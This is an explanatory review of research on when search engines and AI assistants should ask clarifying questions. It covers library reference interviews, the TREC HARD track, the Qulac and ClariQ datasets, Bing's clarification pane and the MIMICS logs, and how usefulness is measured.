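# Clarifying Questions in Conversational Search: When They Help an AI Assistant Learn What Users Want

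## What clarifying questions are for and how their usefulness is measured

A clarifying question is one that a search engine or AI assistant asks about a user's request, before or along with its answer, to learn something the wording of the request leaves open. Librarians asked such questions long before search engines existed. Since 2019, researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies how people find things in large collections, have been testing when machines should ask them too. Since 2023, they have run similar tests on assistants built from language models.

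Suppose a user types "Bellevue" into a search engine. The word could mean a city in Washington State or Nebraska, Bellevue University in Nebraska, the Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, or the Bellevue Theater in Amsterdam. *Asking Clarifying Questions*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues, used this query in a search experiment where participants had to imagine planning a holiday in the Washington city. The engine receives only the word and has three options. It can guess, and fill the page with results for the Bellevue most people look for. It can include a page or two about each of several Bellevues near the top of the results. Or it can ask, "Which Bellevue are you interested in?"

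When a request is ambiguous, a system that guesses one meaning helps the users who meant it, but the others have to start again. Web search engines have mostly covered several meanings in their results instead, which works tolerably well on a large screen. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, point out that users then have to sift through the mixed results, and that a small screen or a spoken reply has little room for them. Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions*, make the same point about chat, where a system gives one answer to each request. The case for asking a clarifying question is therefore stronger when a system has less room to present alternatives.

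A system can also mix these options. Aliannejadi and Crestani (2019), in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, describe one that retrieves documents first, estimates its confidence in them, and asks a clarifying question only when that confidence is too low. In another of their examples, a user types the name of an academic conference, and the system replies with the submission deadline and an offer to say where the conference will take place.

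### The basic terms

An ambiguous request, such as "Bellevue", has two or more distinct meanings. A faceted request has a single meaning but several aspects that the user might care about. Aliannejadi and colleagues give the example of "Neil Young", where one person wants to buy his albums, another wants his tour dates and a third wants sheet music. A request can be both ambiguous and faceted. Once the user has settled on the Bellevue in Washington, it is still unclear whether the engine should show hotels or local history.

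Many systems show candidate answers, which are ready-made replies the user can pick from, alongside the question. Users in the Bellevue experiment saw up to five, and clicking one added it to the query and ran the search again. This saves typing, but it also gives whoever writes the list some influence over the reply. One of the deliberately bad questions in the experiment was "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?", with the candidate answers history, facilities, address, homepage and contact information. A user planning a trip to Bellevue in Washington State could only ignore the question or click an irrelevant answer.

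A leading question is one whose wording, order or offered answers push the user towards a reply they would not otherwise give. Librarians have long worried about this, and they usually distinguish open questions, which people answer in their own words, from closed ones, which restrict them to a few choices. *Are We Getting Warmer?* (Radford and Connaway, 2007) collected examples of both from library chat services, including the open question "How are you hoping to use this information?" and the closed question "Do you want the Trenton or Washington representatives?" The closed question seems harmless if the user wants a New Jersey politician, since those two cities probably exhaust the possibilities, but a closed question can mislead when the right answer is missing. Guidance for librarians in *SPEC Kit 296*, published by the Association of Research Libraries, advises against offering choices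 too early, because some people will take one even when it is not what they need.

Over-asking means asking when the expected improvement in the answer is worth less than the user's time and patience. Some requests need no question. In one of Radford and Connaway's examples, a user cannot find a court form called a Writ of Execution, and the librarian simply supplies its number and a link. Even a well-phrased question would have been a nuisance there.

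### Four meanings of "useful"

Researchers have called clarifying questions useful for four different reasons: the search results that follow are better ranked, people click on the question, people are satisfied afterwards, or the final result is closer to what they wanted. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating one of these as if it were another.

Better ranking is the easiest benefit to test. Someone writes down what the user wants, assessors mark which documents fit, and the researcher compares the ranking before and after the question. Aliannejadi and Crestani give the example of the request "dinosaur". Of ten documents relevant to the topic, six may serve one facet and four another, so a ranking that looks fine for the topic can be poor for a particular person. The test doesn't measure the user's effort, so a question that takes a minute to answer can score as well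 as one that takes two seconds.

Clicks come from real behaviour and are available in enormous numbers. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, treats them as a proxy for the quality of a question but cautions that the interface matters, because people on an ordinary results page can skip the question and go straight to the links. People also click on mediocre questions. In the Bellevue experiment, participants clicked on about 26% of the low-quality questions they saw, 66% of the middling ones and 63% of the good ones, so clicks alone did not separate the middling questions from the good ones. Yet a separate user study, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), found that middling questions did harm, and that people might be better off with no question than with a middling one.

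Satisfaction is closer to what a company presumably cares about. Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024) focus on it in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* and warn that badly timed or unsuitable questions frustrate people. Researchers can ask for a rating in experiments, but they have to infer satisfaction from logs. Zamani and colleagues look for signs of dissatisfaction, such as leaving a clicked page almost at once or retyping nearly the same query within a few minutes. But satisfied people may not know what they have missed. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), Taylor quoted a librarian on the frustration of serving undemanding users: "you know you haven't gone far enough, yet they are satisfied." The same worry applies to reliance, the user's willingness to use an answer unchanged, because people can rely on a bad answer.

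The remaining sense is fidelity, or how closely the final result matches what the user wanted, including wishes they never stated. Some wishes are hard constraints, which the result must meet (the hotel has to be in Washington State), and others are preferences among acceptable results (a room with a view would be nice). Fidelity is arguably what clarifying questions are for, but it is the hardest of the four to measure because the researcher needs some knowledge of the user's wishes from outside the conversation under test. Taylor thought it a mistake to treat a request as a single event with a fixed right answer, because people revise what they are looking for as they see results. Fidelity also doesn't measure whether the result was worth the questions it took to get there.

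### The measures

Precision at rank 1 is the share of requests for which the first result is relevant. If the first result is relevant for 40 requests out of 100, the score is 0.40. The measure suits a voice assistant that reads out one answer. Results further down don't affect the score.

nDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, scores the order of a whole list. Each relevant result earns credit, and the credit shrinks as the result sinks. In a common version, a relevant result at rank *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1), which comes to 1 at the top, 0.63 in second place and 0.5 in third. The researcher adds up the credit and divides by the total that a perfect ordering would have earned, so that a perfect list scores 1. "nDCG@10" counts only the first ten results. Say that just two pages are relevant to our traveller and that they sit at ranks 3 and 5. The credit is 0.5 + 0.39 = 0.89,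 a perfect ordering would earn 1.63, and the score is about 0.54. If the user's answer to a question lifts the two pages to ranks 1 and 3, the score rises to about 0.92.

A score above 1 is a sign that someone has added up the scores of several lists. Zou and colleagues do this for whole sessions in the Bellevue experiment, where the total is 0.64 for people who saw no questions and around 2 for people who did. This roughly threefold difference seems to come from more searching and hardly at all from better lists. People who saw questions made about six queries each, against fewer than two for the others, and both groups scored roughly a third per query.

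Engagement rate is the share of times a displayed clarifying question receives a click. Zamani and colleagues report it only relative to the average on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, so their figures show which questions attract more clicks than others, but not how often people click.

Rate of gain is the number of relevant results found per second of search time. A user who finds three relevant pages in 60 seconds has a rate of 0.05. If a question helps the same user find four pages but lengthens the session to 100 seconds, the rate falls to 0.04. Rate of gain is the only measure here that accounts for the time a question takes. It is less informative when the user needs only one correct fact.

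### Where the evidence comes from

Live logs record how real users with real needs respond to questions in a working search engine, at a scale no other source approaches. *MIMICS* (2020), a public release of Bing data, covers more than 400,000 queries in its main set. The main weakness of logs is that they do not record what users wanted. Comparisons are also hard to interpret, because the engine chooses which queries get a question. Zamani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own comparison between sessions with clarification and Bing as a whole. *MIMICS* partly addresses the problem with a smaller set of questions that human annotators labelled for quality, though annotators still have to guess what users wanted.

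In controlled user studies, researchers set the purpose of the search in advance. Zou and colleagues recruited 89 people online, gave them a choice of four search tasks, wrote the good and bad questions beforehand, and assigned the order of the questions at random. This design lets them attribute the difference in behaviour to the questions. But the tasks are artificial, and someone paid a few pounds to pretend to be visiting Bellevue may be more patient than a real traveller, or care less about getting the right answer.

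Crowd-written dialogues don't involve a live search. Aliannejadi and colleagues showed online workers a request and a description of one facet of it, told them to assume that this facet was what they wanted, and had them write a reply to a single clarifying question. Once researchers have replies to many questions, other groups can use them to test new systems cheaply. The main weakness is that the workers are given a clear statement of their need, which a person with a vague request lacks. The questions are also limited, because a system can only ask those that already have replies. Aliannejadi and Crestani concede that it is not fully realistic to assume that these include every possible question.

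A user simulator is a program that plays the user and answers the system's questions, and it can run through thousands of conversations overnight. Its designer decides how cooperative the simulated user is, and designers have tended to assume that users always answer, and do so correctly. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) gives reason to doubt this assumption. In its online product-search experiment, between 12% and 17% of real users' answers contradicted the description of the product they were trying to find, and some users gave up from fatigue.

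### From the reference desk to TREC

The practice is much older than any of these methods. Librarians call it the reference interview, and Taylor's article is the classic account, drawn from long taped conversations with librarians in specialist libraries. Taylor distinguished four levels of need: a need the person feels but cannot express, a rambling description in their head, a proper statement of the question, and the question as they put it to the library, trimmed to what they think the library can deliver. The librarian hears only the last and has to work back to the earlier ones. One request for a directory address turned into a search on molds, and another, to check whether a place existed, turned out to be about rat repellents.

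The librarians Taylor interviewed asked about five things: the subject, the person's reasons, the person's background, how the request fitted the library's files, and what sort of answer the person would accept. Taylor thought the reasons probably mattered most. People often cannot define what they want, he wrote, but "they can discuss why they need it." Asking people why they need something is still good advice, although Taylor based it on what librarians said about their own work and admitted that there were no quantitative data on the process.

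An assistant also needs to know when not to ask. Horvitz, at Microsoft Research, addressed this in 1999 in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which lists twelve principles for "mixed-initiative" software, in which either the person or the program can make the next move. One principle is to use dialogue to resolve important uncertainties, while considering the risk of bothering the user needlessly.

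His example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If it was high, it filled in an appointment, and in between, it asked the user. The logic is that an unwanted question usually does less damage than an unwanted action, but a question before a wanted action wastes a little time. The cut-off points changed with circumstances, since an interruption is more disruptive when someone is deep in other work. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week, in effect covering several interpretations without asking a question.

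Search researchers tried the idea on a larger scale in the HARD (High Accuracy Retrieval from Documents) track at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where research groups run their systems on shared test material. Allan describes the procedure in *HARD Track Overview in TREC 2004*. Groups received 50 search topics and submitted their best rankings. They could then send each topic's writer a web page of questions, called a clarification form, which the writer had three minutes to fill in. The groups used the replies to submit new rankings, and the same writer judged the results. A strength of this design is that the person who answered the questions had formulated the need, which is not true of most of the crowd-written data that came later.

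Ten of the 16 groups used the forms. Many improved their rankings somewhat, but several did best, or nearly best, with the rankings they had produced before asking anything. Allan concluded that the value of the forms "remains elusive to determine." The people filling them in enjoyed it immensely, which is another reason to measure satisfaction separately from ranking quality. Most groups had only asked whether certain keywords or passages looked relevant, so the test covered a narrow kind of question. A group at the University of Waterloo found that its forms helped people who knew little about the topic and hurt those who knew a lot.

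The track ran once more, this time only on clarification forms. Allan reports in *HARD Track Overview in TREC 2005* that people spent an average of 116.5 seconds on a form, which is a long time to answer questions before seeing any results. The organisers then made the work part of TREC's question-answering track. All of these trials needed a person to answer each group's forms. In 2019 Aliannejadi and Crestani removed that need with Qulac, a public collection of more than 10,000 question-answer pairs. In Qulac, the same question appears with a different answer for each thing the user might have wanted.

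## Qulac and ClariQ: how much one question can improve search results

Aliannejadi, Crestani, Hamed Zamani and W. Bruce Croft built Qulac (short for "questions for lack of clarity") on the TREC Web Track of 2009 to 2012, an annual test of web search systems. For each query, the track's organisers had listed several things a person might want, and assessors had marked which pages met each need. In Qulac, each of these needs is called a facet, even when the needs come from separate meanings of an ambiguous query. Qulac has 198 topics (57 ambiguous and 141 faceted) and 762 facets, and each facet stands for a different user who types the same query.

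Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote the questions while imagining that they were an assistant such as Microsoft's Cortana. Two workers per topic wrote six questions each after scanning the first three pages of search results for a query, or the autocomplete suggestions when the results didn't help. Two expert annotators then marked invalid and duplicate questions, and wrote new ones for any facet that still lacked a specific question. The final set has 2,639 questions, or about 13 per topic.

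Workers then answered each question as a user with an assigned facet in mind. If the facet description didn't answer a question, they marked it "No answer". The researchers checked a tenth of each worker's answers by hand and disabled copying and pasting. The workers produced 10,277 question-answer pairs, with answers averaging about eight words.

### From query to new ranking

Take the query "euclid", from a user who wants information on the Greek mathematician. One of the questions Qulac holds for this query is "Do you want a biography?", and the worker's answer for this facet is "Yes." The system adds the exchange to the query and searches again. It does so by mixing two sets of word frequencies:

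p(w) = α · p(w | query) + (1 − α) · p(w | questions and answers)

Here *w* is any word, and α sets how much the original query counts. The researchers tuned α on separate data. A page scores well if it often uses the words that are frequent in the mixture. The user's "yes" adds nothing useful, but the question adds "biography", which pages about the mathematician's life are likely to contain.

The researchers report the change in reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. The average over many requests is called mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. For "euclid", reciprocal rank rose by 0.93, about the change from having the first relevant page in fourteenth place to having it in first.

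The same method can make rankings worse even when the user gives a clear answer. A user who typed "dog heat" wanted to know what excessive heat does to dogs. When the system asked about caring for a dog in hot weather, the user replied, "No, I want to know what happens when a dog is too hot." The answer was clear, but reciprocal rank fell by 0.86, perhaps because the relevant pages use other words. In another case, the user wanted to know how to do the sit-and-reach test properly. The system asked whether they wanted to know how to perform it, and they said yes. The question closely matched what the user wanted, but the score still fell by 0.75. A drop in ranking quality may therefore reflect a weakness in the search method rather than a bad question.

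### The oracle and the trained selector

To find out how much one question could help, the researchers used an oracle to select the best question for each facet. The oracle tries every available question together with its answer, compares the new rankings with the assessors' judgments, and keeps the question that puts a relevant page highest. One question chosen this way raised precision at rank 1 from 0.19 to 0.50, a gain of 158%. (The paper's abstract gives a gain of over 170%, which fits nDCG@1 instead.) The gain is smaller for longer lists, with nDCG@20 rising by only 49%, so a question would help most when a voice assistant or chatbot returns a single result. Ambiguous queries gained more than faceted ones.

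A working system has to choose its question before it gets the answer. The researchers' trained selector uses BERT, an early language model from Google, to compare the query, the conversation so far and each candidate question. It also runs a trial search with the question's words and uses the results' scores. In a comparison that included conversations with earlier questions, precision at rank 1 was 0.184 with no question, 0.266 with the trained selector and 0.382 with the oracle, so the selector achieved about 42% of the possible gain. Most of that gain didn't depend on a trained model, since a much cruder method, picking the question whose trial search produces the most widely spread scores, reached 0.255. Compared with asking nothing, the trained selector improved the results for 45% of facets and made them worse for 19%.

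The oracle's figure is a ceiling because the oracle uses information that no search engine has when it asks a question: the user's answer and a list of the pages the user would find relevant. The oracle also benefits from luck. Among 13 or so exchanges, one will often contain a word that happens to lift a relevant page, whether or not the question was sensible, and the oracle always picks that exchange. Outcomes can vary widely between questions. In sample scores from Aliannejadi's *Qulac* repository on GitHub, the answer to question 11 for one facet brings a relevant page from outside the top 100 to first place, while the answers to questions 1, 10 and 12 leave the top 100 without a relevant page.

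This ceiling applies only to these questions and this simple search method, and a better method could exceed it. But treating the 158% as a forecast assumes that a system can tell in advance which exchange will improve the results most.

### What ClariQ added

Every topic in Qulac needs clarification, so a system loses nothing by always asking a question. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) announced a public competition on a larger dataset, ClariQ, which includes requests that need no clarification, so competitors had to decide when to ask as well as what to ask.

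The full dataset, which Aliannejadi and colleagues described the following year, has 298 topics, 48 of them unambiguous, and 3,304 questions. Annotators rewrote the keyword queries as conversational requests and labelled each from 1 (little or no need for clarification) to 4 (highly ambiguous). "What is average charitable donation?" received a 1, "How to prepare for the GMAT?" a 2, "What is von Willebrand Disease?" a 3, and "I'm looking for information on worm" a 4. Two annotators labelled each request and agreed well, and a third settled disagreements. But the labels are opinions about a request's wording and don't measure whether a question would improve the results. Many people who ask what von Willebrand disease is, for example, would probably be satisfied with a general overview.

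The system that predicted the label best used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and reached an F1 score of 0.61 on the test requests. F1 combines the share of a system's assigned labels that are right with the share of true labels it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Another system scored 0.70 on the development data but 0.48 on the test data, which has only about 60 requests, so the test scores may be unreliable. The researchers called the task "rather difficult".

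Choosing a question went worse. The systems were good at finding questions on the right topic, and the best of them placed 87% of the relevant ones among its first 30 suggestions. But the questions they put first hardly improved the search results, as the precision at rank 1 shows:

| | Worst question | No question | Best trained selector | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qulac | 0.145 | 0.184 | 0.266 | 0.382 |
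| ClariQ (test set) | 0.000 | 0.227 | 0.245 | 0.428 |

On ClariQ, the best trained selector achieved about 9% of the oracle's gain. Three of the six systems produced worse results than asking no question, and on mean reciprocal rank all six did, though some by very little. F1 and precision at rank 1 are different scales and aren't directly comparable, but these systems seem to have been better at recognising an unclear request than at finding a question that would help with it.

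One reason is that on-topic questions are easy to find, but a useful one has to come close to what the particular user wants. The competition's organisers give the example of a user who asks about Zurich zoo and wants to know how many elephants it has, but doesn't say so. Asking whether the user wants to know the number of elephants should improve the search results a great deal, but it is a very odd question to ask someone who has only mentioned a zoo. The organisers therefore planned to have people rate questions for naturalness as well as relevance.

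### What happens to the answer

Most of this work added the whole exchange to the query. In *Analysing the Effect of Clarifying Questions on Document Ranking in Conversational Search*, Krasakis, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2020) found that this often makes the ranking worse, and that the effect depends largely on the length of the user's answer. Answers of several words tend to improve the ranking, including a "no" followed by what the user wants instead, but a bare "no" gives the search engine very little information.

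A bare "no" can also make results worse, because the system adds the words of the rejected question to the search, while a person would take the reply as a reason to look for something else. In one Qulac example, a user looking for Alexian Brothers hospitals was asked about a schedule of classes or events and said, "No, I don't need that." The search then included "schedule", "classes" and "events", and reciprocal rank fell by 0.54.

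More surprisingly, a question that guesses wrong can still help, if the user bothers to say what they do want instead of just answering "no". For "euclid", one of the questions was whether the user needed directions to Euclid Avenue, and the worker answered that they were looking for the Greek mathematician. That answer gives a search engine more information than a "yes" to a question offering a biography.

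A system might avoid some of this damage by deciding which parts of the exchange to use. Sekulić, Łajewska and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Usefulness of Clarifying Questions and Answers for Conversational Search*, trained a classifier to make that decision. They labelled 150 exchanges from ClariQ by hand, according to which part contained something worth adding to the query. On their poster, Sekulić and colleagues give these shares, which add up to slightly more than 100%:

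| Useful part | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53% | Asked about a coding bootcamp, the user says no, they want to know about careers for programmers |
| Question only | 11% | Asked whether they want a map of US territories, the user says yes |
| Both | 6% | Asked about the Declaration of Independence, the user says yes, and that they want to know who wrote it |
| Neither | 32% | Asked about the opening hours of hobby stores, the user says no |

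So in about a third of the exchanges, the user's answer gave the system nothing to add to its search. A "no" rules something out, but these systems could not use that information.

The classifier correctly categorised 89% of the labelled exchanges. Sekulić and colleagues applied it to conversations from TREC's 2022 Conversational Assistance Track, with a system that asked a question at every turn. Compared with asking nothing, the share of relevant passages among the first 1,000 results rose by 12%, and nDCG@3 rose by 3%. When neither part of an exchange was classified as useful, adding both anyway lowered nDCG@3 by 13%.

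Even so, the classifier did no better over all the conversations than always adding everything. On several measures the simpler method was slightly ahead, though none of the differences were statistically significant. Sekulić and colleagues stress that their method does equally well with less text. It seems to avoid some harm but give up some benefit elsewhere, perhaps because newer search systems, like the one they used, are less affected by stray words than Qulac's was.

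### Language models as questioners and users

In the most recent work, language models both write the questions and simulate the users. *AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to write questions for ClariQ's requests at several temperatures (a setting that controls how varied a model's output is), score them and discard the weaker ones. GPT-3.5, given the assigned facet, then answered as the user. Random settings determined how long its replies were and how readily they revealed what the user wanted. Both models were well out of date when the study appeared.

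GPT-4's clarifying questions averaged about 16 words, compared with about 10 for the ones people had written for ClariQ. Most of the human-written questions (81%) called for a yes or no, while most of GPT-4's (73%) offered a choice of options. Crowdworkers who ranked questions from five sources found GPT-4's the most helpful and the human-written ones the least helpful.

Search results were mostly better with the model's questions too. When all answers were simulated and a system built on the Llama 3.1 language model ranked the results, nDCG@10 was 0.704 for GPT-4's questions and 0.622 for the human ones. The scores were much closer with BM25, a standard method that matches words, at 0.298 and 0.280. Some of the advantage may come from the wording, since the search included the text of the question, and a longer question that lists several options adds more terms. More importantly, Siro and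 colleagues did not test a version in which the system asks nothing. Their results are evidence that a language model can write better questions than Mechanical Turk workers did, but they don't show whether asking was better than not asking.

The simulated users' answers were also less informative than they seemed. In side-by-side comparisons, human judges rated them about as highly as people's answers. Yet when Siro and colleagues kept the human questions and replaced the human answers with simulated ones, search results got worse on nearly every measure. For example, a user who asked "Tell me about defender" wanted the Land Rover Defender. When asked whether they were interested in a television series of that name, the human worker said no and named the Land Rover. The simulated user replied, "Not exactly, I'm interested in a specific vehicle model," which left out the name the search engine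 needed.

For this request, GPT-4 generated a question that offered a legal defender, a sports defender and a cybersecurity defender as options, but not the car. Listing options makes a question easier to answer only for users whose answer is listed.

Researchers have also begun to measure more than how well pages are ranked. *Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides 518 queries for testing clarification before "deep search", in which an assistant runs many searches before it writes an answer. It scores a system by how much of the content the user wanted is restored by clarification, which is closer to fidelity than a ranking score is.

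### Assigned needs and captive users

The main limit of Qulac and ClariQ is that the workers answered on behalf of an assigned intent and could not leave. Someone who has just read a clear description of what they want can easily repeat it. In one Qulac exchange, the assigned need was to find out who the sports reporters for the *Rocky Mountain News* were. Asked whether they wanted recent news about the paper, the worker said no and asked for a list of its sports reporters, and reciprocal rank rose by 0.88. A real user in a hurry might have typed only "no", which would have given the search engine no useful information. Real users also give wrong answers, as the experiments in product search found, and some give up when a system asks too much.

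Qulac doesn't penalize a system for any of this, and a question can only do harm by making the ranking worse. The Qulac researchers found that results kept improving as the number of questions rose from one to three, and concluded that asking more questions leads to better results. That is roughly what one would expect when users never tire and always reply, so it is weak evidence about how many questions an assistant should ask. AGENT-CQ has the same problem, because its simulated users know the assigned facet and always reply, even if some are evasive.

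The longer conversations in Qulac are artificial in another way, because the researchers assembled them from answers that workers had written separately. In one, the user turns down directions to Euclid Avenue and explains that they want the Greek mathematician. When asked next about related people, they say, "no i only want to know about one particular person", although they have just named him. For ClariQ, Aliannejadi and colleagues also collected 499 three-turn dialogues in which workers replied to questions from a trained system. These workers could see the earlier exchanges, but they too were answering for a need that someone else had given them.

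## Bing's clarification pane: which questions people use

Zamani and colleagues analysed logs of what people did with clarifying questions that Bing displayed 74.6 million times. People searching on Bing can easily ignore a question because the search results are already on the page below it, whereas Qulac's researchers paid workers to reply to every question.

Bing's clarification pane sits between the search bar and the results. It shows one question and two to five short candidate answers in a row. Clicking an answer starts a new search and opens a new page of results. Bing doesn't show the pane for navigational queries, where someone types the name of a website just to get there.

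Software writes the panes, using methods that Zamani, Dumais and colleagues (2020) describe in *Generating Clarifying Questions for Information Retrieval*. The software draws on Bing's records of how people reword queries and what they click, and on a taxonomy of the types of things that queries mention. For example, if many people search for "yucca" and then "yucca for sale", "for sale" is a plausible candidate answer.

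The logs cover about 5.6 million unique queries, and Bing showed different panes to different users for 2.3 million of them. Zamani and colleagues left out any pane that Bing showed fewer than ten times. A relative engagement rate of 1.58 means 58% more clicks per display than average.

### What drew clicks

Most of the questions follow a few templates. The most common, "What would you like to know about ___?", suits almost any query, and it drew relatively few clicks. Templates that make sense for only some queries, such as "Who are you shopping for?", drew many more. The largest gap, about 500%, was between "What are you trying to do?", which drew the most clicks, and "Which ___ do you mean?", which drew the fewest.

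Some of the difference in popularity between templates is probably due to the queries they appear with, because Bing doesn't choose templates at random. It presumably shows "Who are you shopping for?" when a query looks like a search for a present, and someone looking for a present may have more use for a list of options than someone looking up a disease. A template's popularity is therefore not enough to conclude that Bing should use it more often.

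The number of candidate answers had little effect on engagement. Panes with two answers had a relative engagement rate of 0.95, and those with three, four or five had rates between 1.03 and 1.05. Zamani and colleagues suggest that two answers don't always cover everything people might want.

Among panes with five answers, engagement was highest when clicks were spread most evenly, as one would expect if users wanted different things. But some panes with one dominant answer also had high engagement. When Bing asked "What version of Windows are you looking for?", "Windows 10" received over ten times as many clicks as the other versions. Zamani and colleagues think these users had a version in mind and only realised after searching that they hadn't mentioned it.

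The type of query made a larger difference:

| Type of query | Relative engagement rate |
|---|---|
| Natural-language question | 1.58 |
| Any other query | 0.96 |
| Faceted | 1.52 |
| Ambiguous | 0.70 |
| Common | 0.99 |
| Moderately common | 1.02 |
| Rare | 1.01 |

Engagement also rose steadily with query length, even though longer queries usually give more detail about what the user wants. One possible reason is that search engines tend to handle long queries less well, which gives users more reason to try something else. Another is that people who type a full question may be more willing to answer one. Zamani and colleagues treat the result for natural-language questions as an argument for clarification in conversational systems, where people already write in sentences.

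### Why ambiguous queries drew fewer clicks

On Bing, clarifying questions were less than half as popular for ambiguous queries, which have several distinct meanings, as for faceted queries, although one would expect the opposite. Zamani and colleagues offer an explanation based on which answers people clicked. Clicks fell much more steeply from the first answer to the second for ambiguous queries, which suggests that most users had the same meaning in mind. If so, the top results probably covered that meaning already, and these users could go straight to them.

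In Qulac, by contrast, clarifying questions helped more with ambiguous queries than with faceted ones. The two findings are compatible because Qulac weights every listed meaning equally, however few people want it. People who want a rare meaning may benefit a great deal from being asked, but they contribute few clicks because there are few of them.

Zamani and colleagues used software that classified each query as ambiguous or faceted based on the question and answers in its pane. A query whose pane asked "Which ___ do you mean?" would presumably count as ambiguous, and that template had the lowest engagement of all. We can't tell from the logs whether users disliked the question or didn't need it.

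### Whether the pane left people better off

Zamani and colleagues found 16.6% less dissatisfaction in sessions where people used the pane than on Bing as a whole. They judged dissatisfaction by signs such as quickly reworded queries.

This doesn't show that the pane caused the improvement. Bing chose which queries got a pane, and people chose whether to use it. Someone who sees a suitable answer will probably click it and be satisfied, while someone who sees five useless ones will ignore the pane and be left out of the comparison. The bias could also make the pane look less helpful than it is, if people tend to use it when their results are poor.

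The obvious remedy is to show the pane to a random half of the people who type a given query, then compare the two halves, including people who didn't click. Zamani and colleagues warn that even these results would be hard to interpret, because clicking the pane produces a new query and a new results page, which changes the behaviour they would be measuring. They left a full study of satisfaction to later work.

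In 7.3% of the interactions with the pane, people clicked more than one answer. Zamani and colleagues see this as a sign that people were exploring a topic, but some may have clicked another answer because the first didn't help.

### What annotators thought of the panes

Microsoft also had trained annotators judge the panes for 2,000 queries, with three people rating each one. They first skimmed several pages of results to see what the query could mean. They rated 6.4% of the panes Good, 86.5% Fair and 7.1% Bad.

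Most panes fell short of Good because the standard was very demanding. A Good pane had to be useful, comprehensive, easy to understand, grammatical and varied, with its answers in order of importance. Failing any one of these requirements was enough to lower the rating to Fair. The annotators could usually think of an intent that the pane had missed, which is almost inevitable for a broad query such as "Neil Young" because a pane has room for only five answers.

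The annotators were much happier with the results pages that appeared after a click. They rated 89.1% of these pages Good, meaning that the information for the chosen answer was correct and easy to find near the top. This is the most direct evidence in the Bing data that the pane can help, because it suggests that if what the user wants is on the list, the next page will usually provide it. But the annotators gave no comparable rating to the original page, which may have been just as good.

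### The public datasets

Researchers outside Microsoft can't use the full logs, but they can use *MIMICS*, a three-part collection of queries and panes from September 2019. Few of its panes have both click data and ratings, so Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues (2022) built *MIMICS-Duo* by having crowdworkers rate panes that already had click data.

| Dataset | Queries | Panes | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
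| MIMICS-Click | 414,362 | 414,362 | Clicks, with one pane per query |
| MIMICS-ClickExplore | 64,007 | 168,921 | Clicks, with several panes per query |
| MIMICS-Manual | 2,464 | 2,832 | Annotators' ratings |
| MIMICS-Duo | 306 | 1,034 | Clicks and crowdworkers' ratings |

The datasets give each pane an engagement level instead of a click rate. Level 0 means nobody clicked, and levels 1 to 10 divide the remaining panes into ten groups of roughly equal size, from the lowest click rates to the highest.

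In MIMICS-Click, only 71,188 of the 414,362 panes, or 17%, received any clicks. This is a share of panes, not users, and Microsoft chose the queries for variety, so the figure doesn't reflect how often people click on panes across Bing overall. Bing also showed many of the panes only a few times, so a pane with no clicks wasn't necessarily useless. If one user in twenty clicks a certain pane, ten displays will produce no clicks about 60% of the time.

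Most of these panes don't contain a question. In about 95% of those in MIMICS-Click, the text above the answers is "Select one to refine your search." Research on this data is therefore mostly about lists of options, and provides less evidence about how to word a question than you'd expect from the number of panes.

The panes that do contain a question allow a comparison between clicks and ratings. *MIMICS* gives the average engagement level of each template in MIMICS-Click, and the average rating that annotators gave to the question on its own, from 0 for Bad to 2 for Good:

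| Template | Engagement (0–10) | Rating (0–2) | Panes in MIMICS-Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you like to know about ___? | 0.58 | 1.94 | 158 |
| Which ___ do you mean? | 0.61 | 2.00 | 76 |
| Which ___ are you looking for? | 1.73 | 1.68 | 22 |
| What would you like to do with ___? | 1.96 | 2.00 | 60 |
| Who are you shopping for? | 1.96 | 1.57 | 7 |
| What are you trying to do? | 3.38 | 1.00 | 3 |

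The two templates that drew the fewest clicks have nearly perfect ratings, and the one that drew the most has the worst rating, although that rating is based on only three panes. There is more data on query length, and it shows the same conflict. From one-word to five-word queries, average engagement rose from 0.52 to 1.45, while the average rating of the question fell from 1.73 to 1.38. Ratings of the new results pages also fell slightly. The Microsoft researchers concluded that engagement and quality don't necessarily go together.

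### Choosing panes by their expected clicks

Microsoft's software can generate several panes for the same query, so Microsoft has to pick one. Zamani and colleagues trained a model to do this. They assumed that a good pane should cover the things people tend to want when they type the query, especially the most common ones, and that its answers should fit the question and each other.

The model uses two years of Bing records to estimate what people want from a query, based on the longer queries they switched to and the titles of the pages they clicked. It then compares each candidate answer with each of these aims, giving common aims more weight. A separate part checks whether the answers belong together, partly by looking up what type of thing each one is. Zamani and colleagues trained the model on pairs of panes for the same query, treating the more clicked pane as the correct choice, and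 then adjusted it using a small set of annotators' ratings.

On 3,925 test queries, the panes that the model ranked first had a 92% higher engagement rate than those chosen by an earlier Microsoft model. Combining the model with simpler features, such as the question template and the length of the query, raised the gain to 106%. The share of new results pages that annotators rated Good rose much less, from 75% to 82% with the model alone and to 85% with the combination.

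Engagement and the quality of results pages didn't always improve together. A ranking system that used the simpler features without the new model increased engagement by 67%, but the share of Good results pages stayed at 75%. The share of Bad ones fell from 12% to 5%. A model based on BERT alone increased engagement by 26%, while the share of Good pages fell slightly, to 72%.

Zamani and colleagues calculated all these gains from past logs by looking up how many clicks each chosen pane had received. They kept only queries whose panes differed in engagement, so the gain over all of Bing's traffic would probably be smaller.

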